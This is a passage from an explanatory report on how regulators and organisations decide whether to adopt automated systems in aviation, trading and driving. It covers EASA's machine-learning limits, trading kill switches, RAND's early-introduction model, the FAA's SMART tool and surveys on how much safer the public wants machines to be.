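How much evidence a component needs depends on the worst effect of its failure. Levels A to E correspond to catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would not at first accept machine learning in components at levels A or B. Designers can normally assign a lower level to one component if an independent one backs it up, but EASA ruled this out within the parts of a system that contain machine learning. A draft industry standard, described in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), also excludes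 levels A and B and covers only networks trained on labelled examples and then left fixed.

These limits rule out replacing a pilot with a trained network alone, because a pilot's errors can be catastrophic. The limits reflect a lack of accepted ways to show compliance and are not evidence that trained networks fail more often than people. They also depend on a correct hazard rating. Boeing gave MCAS a rating that corresponds to level C, which was too low, and a similar mistake could allow machine learning in a function that can destroy an aircraft.

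In June, EASA (2026) released a new draft of its concept paper, which explores operations where the human user is remote or absent and adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Binding rules are further off. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the first proposed regulations cover systems that assist or cooperate with people, and that a second proposal will apply the general standards to each area of aviation. In September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to comments on the first proposal.

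### Trading limits and kill switches

Financial regulators concentrate on limiting the damage when a trading program goes wrong, and don't ask the firm to show that the program makes fewer mistakes than a human trader. The SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The broker must control these checks itself and review them every year.

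The EU's rules, which have applied since 2018, are more detailed:

- Before an order leaves the firm, automatic checks must compare its price, value and volume with limits, and cap the number of messages the firm sends.
- Besides testing new programs and limiting their first release, the firm must check each year that its systems can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.
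- Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.
- A kill switch must let the firm cancel any or all of its outstanding orders immediately.

The American rule does not mention a kill switch by name, though exchanges commonly offer one. Regulation SCI, another American rule, requires exchanges and some other market operators to test their systems but does not cover most trading firms.

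A rule works only if firms build effective controls to comply with it. The Market Access Rule was already in force when Knight's old code ran out of control, and in 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. Alerts are weaker than automatic blocks because someone has to act on them, which Citigroup's staff failed to do. A kill switch stops new orders but cannot undo completed trades.

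Limits on each firm do not cap how much all firms can sell together. If 20 firms each have a limit of $500 million and their programs all respond to the same signal, they can sell $10 billion without any firm exceeding its limit. Exchanges' automatic trading pauses give some protection against this. Roads have no equivalent of either control, because a car can seriously injure someone before any limit on accumulated damage could apply.

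### The cost of waiting for safer cars

A strict safety threshold prevents some deaths by keeping unsafe systems off the road, but it also leaves people driving for longer. Kalra and Groves of RAND compared these effects in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled 500 possible futures under three policies, which allow automated cars to be sold when they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than human drivers.

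In the long run the 10% policy saved more lives in every future they examined, and over the first 15 years it did so in nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. RAND gives one comparison in detail:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale, compared with human drivers | 10% better | 90% better |
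| Year in which cars become 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year in which they drive 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

These numbers are not forecasts. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model calculates deaths from values users must supply for the speed of adoption, the rate of improvement and the effect on how much people travel. Much of the advantage of early sales comes from assuming that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing automated vehicles, and states that he had no influence on the work.

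In principle, an average safety figure includes deaths from shared faults, but nobody can measure that average before the faults appear. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that self-driving cars have 10% fewer deaths than human drivers would take about 51 billion miles, and showing 10% fewer reported crashes would take about 290 million. A regulator that used the 10% threshold could therefore approve cars that were worse than human drivers.

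A single bad event can also cancel a small safety advantage. Suppose automated cars drive 1% of American miles, over which human drivers would cause about 390 deaths a year. Cars that are 10% safer would save 39 lives, so one shared fault that killed 40 people would cancel the year's benefit, whereas it would cancel only about a ninth of the 350 or so lives saved by cars that are 90% safer. In RAND's example, however, shared faults would have to kill more than 10,000 extra people a year for 50 years to cancel the advantage of starting early.

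The other risk is losing public trust. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. As a rough estimate from RAND's figures, early introduction would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeded 47%. This assumes that a backlash would end automated driving for good, with no lives saved, and that waiting carried no such risk. A temporary ban would do less harm, so the chance would have to be higher. The Cruise collision suggests that a backlash can be limited to one company, since it ended Cruise's taxi service while Waymo's continued to grow.

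Besides selling early or waiting, a company can start with a limited fleet and expand it as its safety record improves. This lets the company learn from driving on public roads while exposing far fewer people to an undiscovered fault. Waymo did this, and its 82% reduction in injury crashes now exceeds even RAND's 75% threshold, though it has not yet been shown to reduce deaths by that much. A new company has no such record and cannot use Waymo's to show that its own vehicles are safe.

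## Whether organisations adopt what performs better

Several well-known decisions don't fit the prediction that organisations with a safety mandate will adopt a system once it measurably outperforms people. This prediction is part of the argument for replacement. If it were true, well-proven systems would be in wide use and unproven ones would not.

| Decision | Evidence of better performance at the time | Outcome |
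|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in San Francisco, 2023 | Thin | Approved |
| Driverless taxis in New York, 2025 | Strong for injuries, but from other cities | Tests only, with a person at the wheel |
| One pilot in cruise on European airliners | No proof of equal safety | Refused for now |
| Formulas in clinical psychology | Strong | Little used |
| Formulas in consumer lending | Strong, from lenders' own losses | Widely used |
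| Trading programs | Good on trading costs, little on dangerous errors | Widely used |
| The FAA's planning tool for air traffic, 2026 | None published on safety | In use nationwide |

Only the European refusal and the lenders' formulas clearly fit the prediction, and lenders have no safety mandate. TCAS and Auto GCAS support it better, although the United States required TCAS only after two mid-air collisions. These cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often the prediction fails, but comparing them shows what else affects the decision to adopt.

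### Taxi permits and prediction formulas

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Waymo had driven only a few million rider-only miles by then. John Reynolds, a commissioner and former Cruise lawyer, acknowledged that the state did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but he believed the cars could make roads safer. Waymo's later record supports him, but Cruise, which received the same permission, lost its driverless permit 11 weeks later.

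New York was more cautious, although it had much better evidence. In August 2025 the city gave Waymo its first permit to test there, with a trained person behind the wheel. Waymo had already reported large reductions in injury crashes over tens of millions of miles. Some local testing made sense because New York's streets and winters differ from Phoenix's, but state law required a person at the wheel whatever the tests showed. Regulators can also give partial permission, as when California barred Waymo from freeways but not city streets.

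Formulas for predicting patients' outcomes have been available since before Meehl's 1954 review, but most clinicians still don't use them. In a 2009 survey of American clinical psychologists, Scott Vrieze and William Grove found that nearly all relied on their own judgement, while only about a third used formulas. In *Causes and Effects of My Disturbing Little Book* (1986), Meehl listed reasons for the resistance, including fear of losing work, threats to experts' self-image and a belief that formulas dehumanise patients. A more defensible reason is that an average gain of about 10% in accuracy may not justify the work of collecting the data.

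American lenders adopted similar formulas much more readily. Fair, Isaac sold its first credit-scoring system in 1958, and by the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many of the country's home loans, were urging lenders to use credit scores. Lenders lose their own money when they predict badly, and they can measure the loss, whereas psychologists may never find out that their predictions were wrong.

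### The FAA's AI planning tool

The newest case is SMART, an AI tool that helps the FAA plan air traffic. It combines about 200 streams of data, such as weather, airline schedules and controller staffing, to predict congestion and recommend changes to routes and departure times. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the tool as a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems and leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

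*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and forward recommendations to the agency's command centre in Virginia. The command centre sends them to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to follow them. SMART therefore has much less authority than supervised automation. When the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence as the supplier, it explained that the same contract covers a second system, which command centre managers will use to adjust flight schedules and paths to relieve congestion.

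The FAA began using SMART around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026. On 10 November it announced that it was extending the tool to all 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports. The FAA said SMART had helped to find better routes for 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours saved in total.

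These results measure efficiency rather than safety. If a poor forecast sent too many aircraft through one controller's airspace, the flights might still save time while the controller's workload rose. To detect this, the FAA would have to compare controllers' workload and how often aircraft came too close together, with and without the tool.

More than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA on 9 October to pause SMART. Their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) requested any signed safety assessment and the results of tests in severe weather and during outages. They also asked whether controllers could override a recommendation that their managers had accepted. They pointed out that White House guidance treats AI in traffic control as high-impact, a category that requires testing before deployment, operator training and an independently reviewed impact assessment.

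Four days later, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to review how the FAA had managed the tool's safety risks and which numerical measures it used to judge performance (Wilkinson, 2026, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*). They were concerned that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information" (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*). Language models are known for inventing facts in this way. Whether the concern applies to SMART depends on which models it uses, and the lawmakers who wrote on 9 October were still asking the FAA about that.

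Those lawmakers understood that the Washington launch would begin a 90-day evaluation, but the FAA announced the national expansion after 50 days. Ryan notes that the announcement did not address their questions about testing and training. On 24 November, House Democrats wrote again, calling SMART "largely untested" and citing the nationwide halt to flights on 13 November. A telecommunications fault caused the halt, so it is not evidence against SMART, but it is a good reason to ask what happens if SMART fails. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, the FAA declined to comment and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly.

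The FAA's public answer is mainly that people remain in charge. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said at the launch that a human would always manage American airspace, and he has called the tool essentially "dumb AI". Human authority limits the harm a bad recommendation can do, but because of automation bias it doesn't show that the tool is safe. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's head, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool* that better tools would lead to much better decisions. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), he called the airspace safe but inefficient. By his account, then, the FAA is adopting SMART mostly to save time and fuel, not because it has measured an improvement in safety.

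The controllers' union does not object to planning software in principle. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* reports that the union's president, Nick Daniels, said in April that "humans will separate airplanes" but that controllers had lacked a system for managing the airspace before the day begins. BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reports that by November the union was complaining that the FAA had not consulted it on the tool's design, testing or introduction.

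### What manufacturers, unions and insurers want

Plans to remove a pilot meet much stronger resistance than tools that give advice. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on long flights with one pilot in the cockpit much of the time, which could reduce the crew from three or four pilots to two. The saving is a large part of the manufacturers' case, but they also argue that a new cockpit would monitor the pilot on duty and help with failures. Airbus can also cite the lower fatal accident rates of more automated jets, although those jets flew with at least two pilots.

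In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' unions in a campaign against these plans. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Sara Nelson, who leads an American flight attendants' union, calls smaller crews "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". Jason Ambrosi, president of the pilots' union ALPA, says that two pilots check each other's work and share the load when something goes wrong, and that one can take over if the other is incapacitated. EASA's researchers found that nothing in today's cockpit fully replaces these functions.

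Unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, so neither side's motives show which is right. Lower costs would be a benefit if the flights were equally safe. But evidence could do little to change the ITF's position, since its 2024 resolution opposes any future cut in crew requirements, however much cockpits improve.

Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, wants credible data before insurers price automated miles differently from human-driven ones. The data would need to show how often automated cars lead to claims, how much the claims and repairs cost, and what caused the crashes.

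Insurers cannot work out the total cost of claims from a crash rate alone. If an automated car had 80% fewer claims but each cost three times as much because of expensive sensors, the total cost would fall by only 40%, since 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Waymo's studies with Swiss Re help insurers estimate the number of claims, but an insurer covering another company's cars would still need that company's loss data. Asking for this data is reasonable for setting prices, but it is less relevant to whether the cars reduce injuries, because an expensive sensor adds to the repair bill without hurting anyone.

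### Why the FAA withdrew single-pilot permission for some jets

The FAA used to let specially trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, although those models normally require two pilots. It withdrew these exemptions in September 2026. Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*, reports that a review had found "widespread noncompliance" with the exemptions' conditions. According to a summary published with the article, some training providers had incomplete or falsified records or had trained pilots improperly, and the FAA denied or withdrew the exemptions of 13 of the 14 providers.

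The technology in the jets was not the main issue, but the FAA acted on more than paperwork. The same summary reports that Citations flown by one pilot had twice the accident rate of those flown by two. The single-pilot group included people whose training was inadequate, so this does not show that a well-trained pilot flying alone is twice as dangerous. It also does not show that proper training would remove the difference. To separate the effect of flying alone from that of inadequate training, the FAA would need accident rates for single pilots who had met all the conditions, and poor records make those pilots hard to identify.

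The FAA may still allow single-pilot flying in these jets again. According to *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026), Bedford was open to using a supplemental type certificate, an approval for a change to an existing aircraft design. Applicants would have to show equivalent safety through extra training and possibly aircraft modifications. A business aviation association told Bedford that it had compelling data in favour.

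Automated systems can lose permission in the same way. A safety case for a driverless taxi may depend on clean sensors, trained remote staff and a fixed operating domain. If the company stops meeting those conditions, its earlier test results no longer apply to the service passengers use.

### How much safer the public wants machines to be

In surveys, people usually say they want machines to be much safer than humans. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu and colleagues asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, in some scenarios from self-driving cars and in others from human drivers. By comparing the answers, they estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally tolerable. Half the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than the current traffic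 risk.

Four to five times as safe means a 75% to 80% reduction in risk. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet that standard, although its record on deaths is still too short to judge. The stricter demand is for a 99% reduction, which no company has demonstrated.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2021), Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan ran three studies with 4,566 participants and also found that people demand a very high level of safety from self-driving cars. The researchers attributed this partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who believes this has little reason to switch to a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver.

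That belief is often mistaken, but the reasoning is sound for many careful drivers. Suppose a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes and everyone drives the same distance. The other nine tenths crash at 56% of the average rate (0.5/0.9), so a self-driving car would have to be 44% safer than the average driver to match them. A regulator deciding about traffic as a whole should still count the dangerous tenth, because replacing those drivers would save the most lives.

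General polls measure something vaguer. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults whether widespread use of driverless passenger vehicles would be a good or bad idea for society. Of these, 44% said it would be a bad idea, 26% said a good one, and most of the rest were unsure. In the same survey, 87% wanted driverless vehicles to be tested to a higher standard than ordinary cars.

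In early 2025, the motoring organisation AAA asked American drivers whether they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it. Only 13% said they would, up from 9% a year earlier, while about six in ten said they would be afraid to and the rest were unsure. The question included no information about the vehicle's safety or manufacturer. Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week at the time, so a service can grow quickly even if most people say they would be afraid to use it.

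People seem at least as wary of aircraft without pilots. In a 2017 survey of about 8,000 people in several countries by the bank UBS, 54% said they were unlikely to take a pilotless flight and 17% said they were likely to. The survey is old and doesn't cover today's proposals. Someone who refuses to board a pilotless aircraft might accept one pilot resting during the cruise, and few passengers would notice a tool like SMART.

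### How people react to a machine's mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested how people respond to seeing a machine make mistakes. In several experiments, participants had to predict how well business students would do, based on their applications. They could earn a bonus for accuracy and had to choose between a human's predictions, usually their own, and a statistical model's. Some had first seen the model's predictions and how far off they were.

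People who had seen the model make predictions about students were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Choosing the human reduced their expected bonus. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistakes. This could explain why one strange crash damages trust in a driverless taxi company more than thousands of ordinary crashes damage trust in human drivers, although the comparison is imperfect because a crash is much more frightening than a wrong prediction about a student.

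Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore seemed to find the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answers. They moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm instead of a person. The effect was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate.

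The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail, whereas Dietvorst's turned against it only after seeing its errors. They suggest people may trust a new system too much at first and too little after its first public mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues later found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers, even slightly. This may help explain why agencies stress that staff can reject a tool's recommendations. But letting people make small adjustments can make a system more acceptable without making it safer, and experts' corrections often make a formula's predictions worse.

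### Whether a stricter standard is a bias

Demanding more from a machine is reasonable when its risk is poorly known. Suppose the best estimate for each of two systems is 20% fewer deaths than with human drivers, but the plausible range is 15% to 25% fewer for the first and anywhere from 70% fewer to 30% more for the second. A regulator would have good reason to approve the first for wide use and limit the second to a small fleet, especially since a shared fault could affect every copy. This caution should shrink as the evidence improves.

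Uncertainty can't easily explain the results from China, because Liu and colleagues stated the risk in each scenario. Respondents may not have believed the numbers, or may have cared about something besides the number of deaths. Dietvorst's experiments are clearer evidence of bias. His participants had seen the model do better, nobody's life was at risk, and many still chose the option likely to earn them less.

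Consent is another possible reason. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times higher when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them. A taxi imposes risk on pedestrians, who, unlike its passengers, didn't choose it. This supports a rule that automated cars must not increase the danger to pedestrians, but it doesn't justify keeping human drivers who are more dangerous, because pedestrians never agreed to that risk either.

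Uncertainty over liability is a better reason for new law than for a higher safety threshold. The victim of a crash between human drivers usually knows whom to sue, but after a software failure the owner, the manufacturer and the software supplier may blame one another. Britain dealt with much of this problem in 2018 by making the insurer of an automated vehicle pay the victim first and letting it recover the money from whoever was responsible. Such a law can get victims compensated without requiring the car to be five times as safe as a human driver.

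A stricter standard for machines is therefore partly justified, and one way to tell caution from bias is to ask what evidence would satisfy it. Requiring even the pessimistic estimate for a machine to be better than the human rate sets a test that a company can pass. Anyone who would still refuse a machine that passed needs another reason, such as the value of a human job or the unequal distribution of harm.

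### What predicts adoption besides performance

Money is the clearest factor in adoption. Lenders and psychologists had similar formulas, but lenders kept the gains from better predictions. Trading firms also kept the profits from faster trading, while other investors bore some of the losses from errors. Profit can therefore speed up the adoption of dangerous systems as well as safe ones. It helps safety most when the organisation that chooses the system also pays for its failures.

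Adoption also depends on whether a system removes anyone. The FAA extended SMART across the country in seven weeks without publishing evidence of its safety, while the plan to fly with one pilot at the controls during cruise stalled after years of research. SMART needs less proof because it can do less direct harm, but it also leaves every controller in place, and controllers can easily reject its recommendations. An organisation may therefore adopt a system that advises staff faster than one that replaces them, even if the replacement has better evidence.

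The law can determine whether an organisation may adopt a system before anyone assesses its performance. California had a procedure for licensing driverless cars, while New York required a person at the wheel. Public opinion probably affects adoption mostly through such laws and through the reaction to accidents. Most Americans surveyed by AAA said they would not trust a self-driving car, but companies needed only legal permission and enough willing passengers to operate.

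A safety mandate seems to work better at stopping unproven replacements than at bringing in proven ones. EASA could refuse smaller crews because the manufacturers had to prove equal safety, but no comparable rule makes a city replace its taxi drivers once a safer system exists. Officials also have more incentive to refuse a system than to approve one, because people can blame the regulator if an approved system kills someone, but nobody can name the people who would have lived if a regulator had approved a safer system sooner.
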